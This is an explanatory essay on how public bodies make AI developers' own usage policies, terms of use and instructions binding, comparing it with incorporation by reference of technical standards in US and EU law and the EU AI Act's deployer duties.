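# When public institutions turn AI developers' own safety guidance into rules

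## How a private document becomes a public rule

Companies that build AI systems publish guidance on how to use them, including lists of forbidden uses, set-up instructions, test results, and plans for dealing with severe risks. A company writes these documents for its own customers and purposes, but public bodies sometimes make them binding on other people. A legislature can require compliance with such a document, a city can sign a contract that contains it, and a sheriff or school board can order staff to follow it. The company's text then works as a public rule, although no public official wrote it.

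A government can make an outside document binding by naming it in a rule instead of reprinting it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Governments have long done this with technical standards for things like cranes, toys and pipelines. The practice is newer for AI, and the outside document may come from the company whose product the rule covers.

Suppose the staff of a small county have begun to use ChatGPT, the chatbot of the developer OpenAI. The commissioners want a safety rule and have nobody to draft one, so they point to OpenAI's usage policy, the list of permitted and forbidden uses that its customers accept by contract. They could write the clause like this:

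> Staff who use ChatGPT shall follow OpenAI's Usage Policies, version of 29 October 2025.

Or like this:

> Staff who use ChatGPT shall follow OpenAI's Usage Policies, as amended from time to time.

The clause with the date is a static reference. It fixes one version, and later changes do not bind anyone until the county adopts them. The "as amended" clause is a dynamic reference, so the author's later changes bind automatically.

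For a year the two clauses have the same effect. On 20 November 2026, OpenAI replaces the text, as it did in reality. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) bar customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including law enforcement, without human review. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) go further and forbid law enforcement uses unless the company has reviewed and approved them. Another rule seems to have loosened. The 2025 text, as quoted in the law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was involved. The 2026 ban covers people who build or offer AI tools that give such advice, which arguably leaves out a clerk who asks ChatGPT a legal question on a resident's behalf.

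Under the "as amended" clause, the county's deputies need a private company's permission from that morning on, and the clerk may no longer need a lawyer. The commissioners voted on neither change. Under the dated clause, the county's rule stays the same, so deputies can continue as before and the clerk still needs a lawyer. But OpenAI applies its current policy to its customers whatever date the county wrote down, so a deputy can now follow the county's rule and breach the contract. This is version drift, the gap that opens when a document, or the product it describes, changes after a public body has adopted the document. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) states that existing agreements continue to apply, including any express permissions in them, so a county that had negotiated such a permission would keep it.

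### Clauses that exist

A sheriff in Oregon adopted something very close to the "as amended" version. The Deschutes County Sheriff's Office's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) allows members of the office to use two chatbots, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. They must "comply with all terms of use" of the tool, keep up with changes to those terms, and notify the IT unit if they break them. Penalties for ignoring the policy run up to dismissal. Because the policy doesn't specify a version of the terms, read literally it means that a deputy who used ChatGPT for police work in December 2026 without OpenAI's approval would violate the sheriff's own rules, even if the sheriff had never revised them. The office may have OpenAI's approval, or may have stopped using ChatGPT since. It is also unclear whether drafting a press release counts as a law enforcement purpose.

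Deschutes County's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) applied nearly the same wording to the county's civilian staff. By 2025 county officials wanted to phase out "unmanaged third-party tools", and a draft revision of the county's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) replaced ChatGPT with GovAI, a product for government users. The draft still required compliance with each tool's terms, but it told employees to track changes to those terms only for tools other than the two approved ones. It did not assign anyone to track changes for the approved tools.

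The broadest wording comes from UC Davis, a public university. Its *UC Terms of Use for OpenAI Services* forbid any use that violates OpenAI's usage policies or "any other guidelines or policies OpenAI provides in writing". This matches OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) almost word for word, which incorporated the company's named policies and "any other guidelines or policies we may provide in writing". Drexel University is private and so only a comparison, but its *Drexel ChatGPT Edu Terms of Use* tell users more bluntly that OpenAI's terms "may change at any time without notice" and that they must comply with the current version.

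All of these clauses refer to terms of use, which contain safety rules alongside licensing and privacy provisions, and none refers to a developer's plan for severe risks. The closest thing to an order to follow a technical safety guide is a line in the sheriff's policy requiring AI tools to be configured securely, "following industry best practices and vendor recommendations". This handful of documents is enough to show that the central case is real, but not how common such clauses are.

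US federal agencies could not write these clauses into a regulation, because a federal regulation must identify the edition it incorporates and cannot include later revisions. Emily Bremer studied the federal practice while working for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure. In *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age*, she defends the restriction, arguing that people need to know what the law is on a given day, and that an agency should judge each new edition for itself, since a sound first edition does not guarantee a sound second. She adds that adopting a private text's future revisions automatically may hand over rule-making power in a way the Constitution does not allow. The restriction can leave regulations out of date, because updating a reference usually takes a new round of public notice and comment. When Bremer wrote,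 the federal workplace safety regulator still had crane standards from the 1960s in its regulations. The restriction does not cover a sheriff's manual or a university's terms of use, and both have clauses that adopt later revisions automatically.

### What AI developers write, and for whom

"Vendor-written guidance" means any document in which a seller or developer explains how to use its own product safely. The vendor, the company that sells to the public body, may not be the developer of the underlying model. These documents differ a good deal in who reads them and in what their writers stand to gain.

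Instructions for use set out a system's intended purpose and how to operate it properly. They are written for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a city or hospital. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act obliges deployers of high-risk systems to follow them. A narrow purpose protects the author, who can answer a complaint by pointing out that the customer used the system for something else, but a purpose that is too narrow leaves the author little to sell.

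A usage policy applies to customers and their users, and its wording can have financial consequences. Under the OpenAI services agreement of May 2025, customers may not use the service in a way that violates OpenAI's policies. If a customer does, OpenAI can suspend its access, in some cases without prior notice. The customer must also indemnify OpenAI, or cover its costs, when a third party brings a claim over use that breached the agreement. Such a breach also removes the customer's protection against claims for indirect damages. Every restriction added to the usage policy therefore adds situations in which the customer pays. Baker Donelson read the policy's October 2025 revision as essentially an attempt to limit liability for what the model produces. These are standard terms, and a large public buyer may negotiate better ones, but a small one probably accepts them as written.

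Model documentation describes what a model does, how its developer tested it and where it fails. Engineers, buyers and outside researchers read it. The developer's risk is more obvious here because a description can become a promise. In the same agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will conform "in all material respects with the Documentation", which gives the company a reason to make the documentation accurate but also to keep it vague.

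A safety framework sets out how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Unlike the other kinds of guidance, it describes the developer's own conduct. Its main readers are governments, investors and the public. A company that writes one early may influence what regulators later ask for, but it also risks being held to what it wrote.

### Three routes to binding force, and a side door

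The most formal route is to incorporate the document into a statute or regulation. Once a federal agency has properly incorporated a document, the law treats it as if it were printed in full in the regulation, and everyone the regulation covers must obey it. Mendelson (2015), in *Taking Public Access to the Law Seriously*, reported nearly 9,500 standards incorporated in the federal code. Bremer reports a rough official estimate that the code would be six or seven times as long if it reproduced all its incorporated material.

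A contract binds only those who agree to it, but a customer can accept OpenAI's agreement by clicking a button or simply by using the service. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *What is Publicly Available Generative AI?* warns state agencies that the terms of public AI tools "may be enforceable against the employee or the agency". The Deschutes County Sheriff's Office, for example, let staff open their accounts with personal email addresses, which raises the question of whether the employee or the office was the customer.

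An agency's internal policy binds its staff because the agency can discipline them. Anyone with an account has already accepted the developer's terms, which a company like OpenAI can enforce by closing the account. When a sheriff's office writes those terms into its own policy, the sheriff can also fire a deputy for breaking them. The Deschutes County Sheriff's Office also required staff to report their own breaches.

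Guidance that doesn't formally bind anyone can also become a rule. The sheriff's policy made optional "vendor recommendations" compulsory in a single line, and model policies work in a similar way. The Ohio Revised Code's *Artificial intelligence policy* (2025) section required every school district to adopt an AI policy by 1 July 2026 and let districts use a state template. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce (2025) told them they could adopt it "as written". One line of that template, *AI in Education*, reads, "Users must also follow the terms of service, including appropriate age limits." The line doesn't specify whose terms, or which date or version. An understaffed district facing a legal deadline has an obvious reason to adopt the whole template. If it does, a developer's terms of service become rules for its teachers and pupils through a statute, a template and a board vote,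 quite possibly without anyone involved having read them.

### Four questions

Legal writing on incorporation by reference returns again and again to the same few problems. Put as questions, they fit any case in which a public body borrows a private text:

- Who answers for the content?
- Who can read it?
- Who controls changes?
- Whose interests shaped it?

Responsibility for a model's output tends to pass from the developer to the customer, and then to the customer's staff. The OpenAI agreement makes the customer solely responsible for how it uses the output. On the customer's side, the Deschutes County Sheriff's Office makes the individual member "solely responsible" for output that breaks the law or office policy. The deputy therefore answers for the results of a rule that the company wrote and the sheriff adopted. Residents who think the rule is bad can vote against the sheriff, but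 not against the people at OpenAI who drafted it.

AI usage policies at first seem easier to obtain than older technical standards. Federal law requires incorporated material to be "reasonably available to the class of persons affected", yet many standards are copyrighted and must be bought; Bremer found the main American toy safety standard on sale for $71. OpenAI's usage policies are free online, with a link to the previous version. But the UC Davis wording, "any other guidelines", could cover a letter to the university's licence office that no student ever sees. OpenAI will give a customer the latest outside audit of its security controls, once a year on written request, but the report counts as confidential information, so the public could not read that part of a rule that relied on it.

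AI differs most from cranes and toys in how changes are controlled. The changelog in OpenAI's usage policies has fourteen dated entries since February 2021, three of them later than the sheriff's policy. The product changes too. Under its services agreement, OpenAI may update the service periodically and promises notice only if an update materially reduces what the service does. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave. A public body that adopts a fixed version of a guide could therefore be left with one that no longer matches the product.

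Capture is the steering of a public rule towards the interests of the industry it governs, and it can happen without lobbying. UC Davis forbids its users to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products by using output from the service, with some narrow exceptions. This is a strange rule for a public research university, and it is there because OpenAI's terms contain it. OpenAI gives a safety reason for its own version, which is that training on its outputs can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. That may well be true. But the rule also protects OpenAI from competitors, and a public body that adopts the whole document has no occasion to ask whether the rule is there for safety or to limit competition.

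Most of the federal debate over incorporation concerns consensus standards, which are technical standards written by committees of several interests under published procedures. According to Bremer, the process must be open and respect due process, participants must represent a balance of interests, and there must be a way to appeal. Committees do not always meet these requirements, but a company writing its own guidance does not try to. OpenAI gives deployers and the public no formal role when it revises its usage policies, and it runs no comment period that it must answer. It hears appeals against mistakes in enforcing the policy, but a county that thinks the policy itself is wrong can only write in like anyone else. Defenses of incorporation that rely on the quality of the committee process therefore apply poorly to vendor-written guidance.

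### The case for adoption

Other arguments apply better to AI. In *Standards, Regulations and Incorporation by Reference*, an interview in the magazine of ASTM International, a large standards publisher, Bremer says that borrowing an existing text saves an agency the cost and delay of writing one and gives it access to expertise it could hardly assemble itself. ASTM has an interest in publishing this view because it sells standards, but the argument is at least as strong for AI. A developer knows things about its model that no county can find out, such as what it tested, which safeguards it switched on and what broke last month. For settings, patches and known faults, "follow the vendor's instructions" is often good advice, and a dynamic reference makes sense because staff need the latest security fixes.

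Public bodies can write their own conditions for AI tools, but this takes staff that small ones may lack. Sonoma County, California's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies Use Authorizations & Restrictions* (2026) sets dated conditions for each approved tool, with separate entries for the free, Go, Plus, Pro and Business versions of ChatGPT. Staff may enter only public information into the free version, and must turn on multi-factor authentication and opt out of data sharing. The county's information systems department and its lawyers reviewed every product on the list. A town with one part-time IT contractor cannot do that for a dozen tools and keep it current. Its only realistic alternative to having no rule may be a sentence pointing to the vendor's terms, which would at least forbid some plainly bad uses.

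Public institutions also don't have to adopt a document whole. Federal agencies sometimes modify a standard, add to it or leave parts out when they incorporate it, as Bremer notes in the ASTM International interview. A county could likewise follow the developer's guidance on how to configure the product but decide for itself whether deputies may use it on a case. The developer's knowledge is a good reason to defer to it on configuration, but hardly any reason to defer to it on whether deputies may use the product, since that decision depends on knowing the county and answering to its residents.

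## Privately written standards in American and European law

Lawyers in the United States and Europe have argued for decades about what happens when governments make privately written technical standards binding. Mendelson counted nearly 9,500 incorporations of such standards in the US Code of Federal Regulations, including over 2,000 of standards from ASTM International and close to 280 of standards from the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. A government database listed 12,486 incorporations in May 2015, but Bremer (2015) points out in *A Multidimensional Problem* that the database counts a standard again each time a regulation refers to it. Bremer estimates that only 2 to 4 per cent of private standards in the United States end up in federal regulations; industry uses the rest without any government order.

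In 1982 the White House budget office issued Circular A-119, which directed agencies to use private standards where practicable instead of writing their own, and Congress put much of that policy into a statute in 1995. Mendelson notes that neither Congress nor the circular's first drafters seem to have expected standards bodies to claim copyright in their standards and charge people to read them. The circular describes the open, balanced committee process behind a consensus standard, but neither it nor the statute appears to stop an agency from incorporating a text written without that process, such as a single company's manual.

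### Who should be able to read the rule, and who should pay for it

Much of Mendelson's case for free access concerns people who have no duty to comply. Parents choosing a baby sling may want to know what the sling standard requires, but in 2015 it cost $51.60. People living near a gas pipeline may want to judge whether the safety rules are strict enough, at roughly $150 per standard. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, *We Need Full Public Access to the Law*, Mendelson puts the fees at $30 to $3,000. The alternative was to read the standards for free in a reading room in Washington.

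Mendelson's second argument is about accountability. An agency may accept a mediocre standard to save money and avoid a quarrel with companies that have allies in Congress. The more standards an agency borrows, the fewer staff it keeps who could write replacements. Voters, courts and people commenting on a draft rule can catch a bad choice only if they can read the text, and the official notice usually refers them to the seller. Mendelson adds that charging for law expresses contempt for democratic government, much as a small poll tax would. This claim is harder to test than the others, but it explains why Mendelson rejects even a low fee.

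Mendelson wants permanent free access on a government website as the remedy. She finds standards bodies' own online reading rooms inadequate because the owner can close them at will and some require readers to waive legal rights first. The sling standard was missing from ASTM's reading room when she looked for it in March 2015.

Bremer shares the goal of free access but worries about the cost. Bremer reports that in 2010 ASTM took in about $35 million of its $54 million operating revenue from selling publications and only about $2 million from members' fees. If sales collapsed, ASTM could raise its fees, which would drive out small firms and consumer groups, or rely on donors, who would gain influence over the content. Bremer thinks paying for worldwide free access would cost the government too much. These are real problems, but the revenue figure doesn't show how much ASTM would lose if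 only the incorporated standards became free, because it covers everything ASTM sells, and the great majority of its standards aren't mentioned in any federal regulation. Mendelson also observes that incorporation can raise demand so much that publishers sometimes charge more for an outdated edition because a regulation still requires it.

Bremer prefers negotiation, and it has produced results. ASTM posted a read-only copy of its toy standard while the consumer safety regulator was drafting its toy rules. It later licensed an association of handmade toy makers to supply the standard to its roughly 650 members for under $10. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the American Petroleum Institute let people read almost a third of its standards online.

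In January 2012, after a publisher's sales office had reportedly asked a congressional staffer for more than $1,000 for a pipeline standard, Congress barred the pipeline safety regulator from incorporating any material into its rules that was not free online. The ban was to take effect a year later. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States, the regulator delayed several rules while it negotiated with publishers. Publishers voluntarily offered free access to about two-thirds of the standards, but the regulator could not get it for several sections of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler code, which it considered essential. In August 2013 Congress dropped the requirement that the material be available on a website but still required it to be free.

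Bremer treats the episode as evidence that a flat mandate doesn't work. The episode does show that an agency cannot promise free access to a text that somebody else owns. But it also fits Mendelson's warning about dependence, because the regulator had no substitute for the boiler code and so had little bargaining power.

Peter Strauss, a law professor at Columbia, would avoid much of this by making fewer standards binding. In a letter to the White House office that reviews regulations, Strauss (2012) used workplace caution signs as an example. The federal rule required the yellow and black shown in a 1967 standard that its publisher had since replaced and that was no longer readily available. Strauss proposed that the regulation itself require opaque glossy yellow and black, and add that colours meeting the current standard are "an assured means for compliance". An employer could use the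 standard or satisfy the rule some other way. The publisher could go on selling its text, which would no longer be law, and the reference could cover new editions without new rulemaking. Where a standard must be law, Strauss argues that the agency should pay for it.

This works well for yellow paint, because a regulator can state what it wants in one sentence. It works less well for boilers, where technical detail makes up most of the rule. A cautious company will also still buy the standard, because following it assures compliance.

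The Administrative Conference of the United States drew on Bremer's research for Recommendation 2011-5 and largely adopted Bremer's approach. In the text printed in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2012), the Conference advises agencies to ask copyright owners to allow free publication and, if the owners refuse, to press for read-only or inexpensive copies. Agencies should post any uncopyrighted material themselves. Because many standards mix requirements with advice, agencies should state which parts of a borrowed text are mandatory. They should also explain the legal effect of any documents that the text cites. The regulation should make sense on its own, with the borrowed text supplying detail.

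The recommendation is not binding, and the Office of the Federal Register, which approves federal incorporations, adopted only part of it. Since 2014, agencies have had to summarise the material they incorporate and discuss what they did to make it reasonably available. Bremer, in *New Rules on Incorporated Standards Encourage Necessary Public-Private Collaboration*, called this "a step in the right direction". Mendelson considered it a missed opportunity, because an agency can discuss its efforts while the public still has to pay to read the material.

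### American courts allow copying

Courts have since done more for free access than the agencies did, mostly by limiting what copyright owners can prevent. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), a federal appeals court let a Texan post a model building code that two towns had adopted as law. The court distinguished standards that private groups write for other purposes, which left the status of most incorporated standards open. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Supreme Court held that officials who make law cannot hold copyright in what they write in that role. Because that rule depends on who the author is, it did not settle the matter for private authors.

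The main ruling on incorporated standards is *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023). ASTM and two other standards bodies had sued Public.Resource.Org, a small nonprofit that posts legal materials online, for posting their standards. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, held that non-commercial posting of incorporated standards was fair use, the exception in copyright law for certain unlicensed copying. The court reasoned that the nonprofit aimed to inform the public about the law, while the publishers aimed to set good technical practice. Standards are also factual works, which copyright protects less strongly, and standards with legal force get even less protection. Copying a whole standard was reasonable where the government had incorporated all of it. The evidence of lost sales was inconclusive, although the copies had been online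 for years. The court did not say that incorporation ends copyright.

On 7 April 2026 the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, extended the reasoning to a business. UpCodes offers free access to building codes and sells tools for searching and annotating them. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) concerned ten ASTM standards that are cited in a model building code and became law in Philadelphia and elsewhere when governments adopted that code. ASTM had since updated nine of them. The judges declined to order UpCodes to remove its copies because it would probably win on fair use. They allowed it to copy even the non-mandatory passages, which can help readers understand the requirements. But they also said they did not know how much of ASTM's revenue came from standards incorporated into law, and that real losses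 could deter ASTM from writing new ones. Bremer's argument lacks the same evidence of losses, and the publishers had not supplied it after more than a decade of litigation. They may still do so, since the ruling is preliminary.

Congress may change how copyright applies to standards incorporated into law. The Congressional Research Service's *Copyright in Standards Incorporated by Reference into Law* (2025) describes the Pro Codes Act, which members introduced in two successive Congresses. Four senators introduced a new version, the *Protecting and Enhancing Public Access to Codes Act of 2026*, in March 2026. A supporter's statement published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) explains that incorporated standards would keep their copyright if they were publicly available. Keith Kupferschmid, head of the Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for rights holders, told a House committee that Congress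 should settle the question because the courts had created uncertainty.

The bill has opponents on both sides. ASME (2026) objects that it would force nonprofits to give their work away. ARL's *Library Copyright Alliance Testifies Against Pro Codes Act* reports that, at the same hearing in April, a lawyer for research libraries proposed that legislatures write standards directly into their codes, so that everyone could tell what was law and therefore free to copy. The hearing ended with a plan to take a rewritten bill to the committee's drafting stage. The main difference for readers is that the court rulings protect independent publishers, whereas the bill would strengthen the standards body's control over its own text.

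### The European Court of Justice on toys and cigarettes

European law reached a similar result in a different way. The EU relies on harmonised standards, which private European bodies write at the European Commission's request. A product that meets one is presumed to satisfy the matching EU law, and the AI Act uses the same presumption. In 2018 Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the Commission for four of these standards, three on toy safety and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused, citing the commercial interests of the bodies that sell them.

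In case C-588/21 P, decided in March 2024, the Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people may need to read them to check whether a product complies. It therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure, based on the rule of law and the principle of transparency. The Court relied on the EU's access-to-documents rules and did not decide whether the standards can be copyrighted.

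The ruling also tests Strauss's proposal. Formally, a toy maker may ignore the harmonised standard and prove safety another way, like the employer with the caution sign. The Court noted that this is hard in practice and treated the standards as law. Labelling a private text as optional may not exempt it from public access or relieve the government of responsibility for it.

An earlier judgment, C-160/20 of February 2022, dealt with industry influence as well as access. EU law caps the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit, and requires measurement by methods from ISO, the international standards body. Many filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. The machine that draws on the cigarette in the test leaves these holes open, but smokers cover some of them with their fingers and lips. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking argued, with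 other groups, that people therefore inhale far more than the permitted amounts. It asked the Dutch authorities to take the cigarettes off the market.

Critics had long tied the method to the companies whose products it measured. In *Whose standard is it, anyway?* (2001), Stella Bialous and Derek Yach used the tobacco companies' internal documents to describe how the industry had dominated ISO's work on tobacco. The EU had also never printed the ISO texts in its Official Journal, where it publishes its laws.

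The Court held that the EU may refer to standards it has not published but cannot enforce them against the public at large. The EU can enforce them against tobacco companies, which can obtain the official text through national standards bodies. The directive therefore remained valid, and the Dutch court had to work out how to test compliance with the emission limits, because the ISO method did not bind the people who had brought the case.

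To challenge the industry's influence, the foundation relied on a World Health Organization treaty that requires governments to protect tobacco policy from the industry's commercial interests. The Court answered that the treaty does not forbid all industry participation, and that companies' involvement in drafting ISO standards was not enough to invalidate the law. The Court set a low bar and did not ask whether a more independent committee would have left the holes open. Anyone alleging capture would presumably need evidence that industry interests had shaped the policy itself, which outsiders rarely have without internal documents like those Bialous and Yach used.

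### When a new edition becomes law by itself

Manufacturers tend to build to the newest edition of a standard, so a regulation that still refers to an older edition can make a safer product technically illegal. Agencies deal with this by declining to enforce the older edition or by declaring the new one equivalent.

For toys and durable infant products such as cribs, Congress chose something between a static and a dynamic reference. When ASTM, a private standards body, revises its toy standard, it must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The revision becomes mandatory 180 days after the notice without any action by the commission, unless the commission decides within 90 days that the change does not improve safety. A similar rule covers durable infant products, but there the commission can also set a later effective date.

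The arrangement suits a regulator whose engineers follow the committees' work and can judge a revision in three months, but it works less well for outsiders. After the commission updated its rule on infant bath seats in 2019, a mother named Lisa Milice sued, complaining that she had to pay to read the new standard. The D.C. Circuit dismissed her case in 2021 because she had filed too late, without ruling on access.

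Recommendation 2011-5 proposed a different compromise, in which anyone could petition an agency to adopt a revised standard by explaining the changes and their costs. The agency would invite comments before approving the revision through a shortened procedure. If it did nothing, the old edition would stay in force. This process is slower than the toy rule, but safer for a public body that may not notice a new edition.

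### Limits on private lawmaking

American constitutional law limits how far a government can hand its powers to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the larger coal producers, with miners' representatives, set wages and hours for the whole industry. The justices objected especially to giving this power to private parties whose interests often conflicted with those of the competitors they would bind. Four years later, the Court upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a public commission decided on them.

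That distinction still holds. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a telecommunications subsidy fund for which a private company calculates the figures used to set compulsory charges, because the federal regulator keeps the final say. A static reference easily passes this test, since officials can read the text before adopting it. A dynamic reference to a private text is much riskier. The US aviation regulator has taken a similar view of aircraft makers' manuals.

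State constitutions can also limit how legislatures use private standards. Pennsylvania required doctors to rate injured workers' disabilities under the "most recent" edition of an American Medical Association guide, and the rating could limit how long a worker received benefits. In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), the state's Supreme Court struck the provision down, reasoning that the association could change its formula however it liked and the legislature had given it no standards to follow. The legislature responded in 2018 by naming one edition. Other states allow such provisions more readily, so county lawyers would need to check their own state's rule.

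Since *Meroni* (1958), EU case law has barred the institutions from giving outside bodies broad policy discretion. The Court of Justice has accepted harmonised standards partly because the Commission requests them, supervises the work and decides whether to publish the reference that gives them legal effect.

### From a committee to one company

When a public body adopts an AI developer's free guidance, price is mostly no longer an issue, and neither is Bremer's strongest objection to open access. Mendelson's worry about private control remains in another form, because the company can replace or remove its web page at any time. A county can address this by asking permission to post the exact version it adopted, as Recommendation 2011-5 would advise. If the company refused, the American fair use rulings would help, but they concerned technical standards in regulations and building codes, and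 courts might treat a sheriff's manual or a contract differently.

Later changes to a developer's policy are harder to manage. A county rule that follows the policy "as amended" gives the developer more freedom than Congress gives ASTM over toy standards, because nobody has to warn the county of changes or give it a fixed period to object. The reasoning in *Protz* applies with some force here, but the nondelegation doctrine limits lawmaking and may not cover an employer telling its own staff which terms to follow. Those terms also affect the people a deputy investigates, who may still have no constitutional complaint.

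Strauss's proposal would work fairly well for AI developers' guidance. A school district could write its own rule that pupils' work must not be used to train AI models, and add that using the vendor's current privacy settings is one accepted way to comply. The vendor could then update its instructions without changing the district's rule. The district would still have to check that the settings did what the rule required. Otherwise the vendor would in effect be deciding what counts as compliance.

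Tobacco companies at ISO had to work through a committee with other members, though critics thought they had dominated it. Rivals on an ASTM committee have a reason to object when a draft favours one firm's product. A developer writing its own usage policy faces no such objection, and free access or a fixed date would not change that. The county would have to identify the objections itself before adopting the text.

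## The EU AI Act makes the provider's instructions binding on deployers

The EU's AI Act contains the most literal AI example of a company's guidance becoming law. Article 26(1), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to follow the instructions for use that accompany the system. Public authorities have this duty too. The instructions come from the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. That company may have built its product on another developer's model, so the instructions a town must follow could come from a small software firm rather than OpenAI or Google.

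When an American agency incorporates a standard, it chooses a finished document that its staff can read first. EU lawmakers instead made providers' instructions binding as a class, before most of them had been written. To keep some control over the content, they listed what the instructions must include and gave deployers duties that still apply when the instructions are wrong.

### Which systems count, and from when

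An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must undergo an outside assessment under the product laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices must. A system can also be high-risk if its purpose falls within an area listed in Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* lists these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Software that helps a public authority decide who is eligible for benefits comes under essential services.

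A provider can argue that a system in one of these areas poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment and register the system. It cannot make this argument for a system that profiles people, as benefits screening normally does. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), having a caseworker make the final decision does not exempt a system either.

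None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A system on the market before the relevant date stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. But if the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed. A town that bought a benefits system this year may therefore have more than three years before Article 26 applies to it.

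Official guidance has also been slow. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, more than three months late. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, point out that the draft covers only classification, with guidance on compliance to follow. The Omnibus added a requirement for the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, with particular attention to the needs of local public authorities, but set no deadline for those guidelines.

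### What the instructions must contain

The Act, as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page, defines instructions for use as the information a provider supplies to inform the deployer of, "in particular", a system's intended purpose and proper use. It defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as specified in the instructions, the technical documentation and "promotional or sales materials and statements". Including sales materials makes it harder for a provider to advertise a system for every kind of benefit claim and then exclude most of them in the manual.

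Article 13, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, sets the minimum content. The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and must give:

- the intended purpose, and the accuracy the provider measured in testing;
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- the human oversight measures, and help with interpreting the output;
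- the maintenance the system needs, including software updates;
- any changes to the system that the provider planned at the time of its first conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

Article 13 forces a provider to disclose weaknesses that it might prefer to leave out. OpenAI's usage policies contain no such requirement, because they cover what customers may do, not how well the product works. Some of Article 13's requirements are conditional, however. The instructions must describe performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate", and the provider is the first to judge when that is. This information may be the most important part of the document for a benefits office.

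Article 9 of the Act also requires providers to first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and inform deployers. In principle, a provider cannot leave a fixable fault in the product and just warn deployers about it. An outsider would struggle to show that a provider had done so, because that requires knowing what else its engineers could have built.

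### Who checks the instructions before sale

Providers of most Annex III systems, such as those for benefits screening, assess their own compliance, including the quality of their instructions, and sign a declaration. According to the Omnibus's preamble, outside assessment bodies currently have a role within Annex III only for biometric systems. Annex I products go through the procedure their own product law requires, which for medical devices often involves an outside body.

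National market surveillance authorities can investigate a system once it is on sale. If one company built both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises that company as the provider, while the national authority still supervises a town that uses the system. The two regulators could then interpret the provider's instructions differently.

Harmonised standards are supposed to make self-assessment less subjective, and providers that follow them are presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards in 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, was published in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The Commission had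 also asked for a standard on transparency and information for users, which would define "complete" and "clear" more precisely. Until it is published, each provider has to interpret those words for itself.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that more than half of the members of the joint committee that writes the standards came from companies or consultancies. The count doesn't show whose wording prevailed, and the national standards bodies vote on the final texts. Many of the people who know how to test these systems work for the companies that make them, while a charity that represents benefit claimants can rarely spare someone for years of technical meetings.

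Companies can therefore influence the instructions twice, first by helping to write the standard for adequate instructions and then by writing the instructions themselves. A court challenge on that ground would be difficult because the Court of Justice held in the cigarette case that companies' involvement in drafting a standard did not invalidate the law. Under the same court's toy safety ruling, people outside the committee should at least be able to read the finished standards.

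### What the deployer must do

Article 26 gives deployers other duties besides following the instructions. They must assign oversight to competent staff with the authority to act, and make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise, and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. Public authorities must register their use of the system and may not use any system that is not in the EU database.

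Article 26(3) protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. If the instructions call for a trained reviewer, the town can decide who that is and how the work fits into the office, but it is less clear that it could decide to have no reviewer. The same paragraph preserves the deployer's other duties under EU and national law, so an office that follows the manual must still hear any applicant whom national law entitles to a hearing.

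Article 26(5) sets the most important limit on the duty to follow the instructions. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use. A town that has seen signs of harm therefore cannot defend itself by saying it followed the instructions. The Act gives deployers more responsibility than the Oregon sheriff's policy gave deputies, who had to report their own breaches of the vendor's terms but had no stated duty to report faults in the terms.

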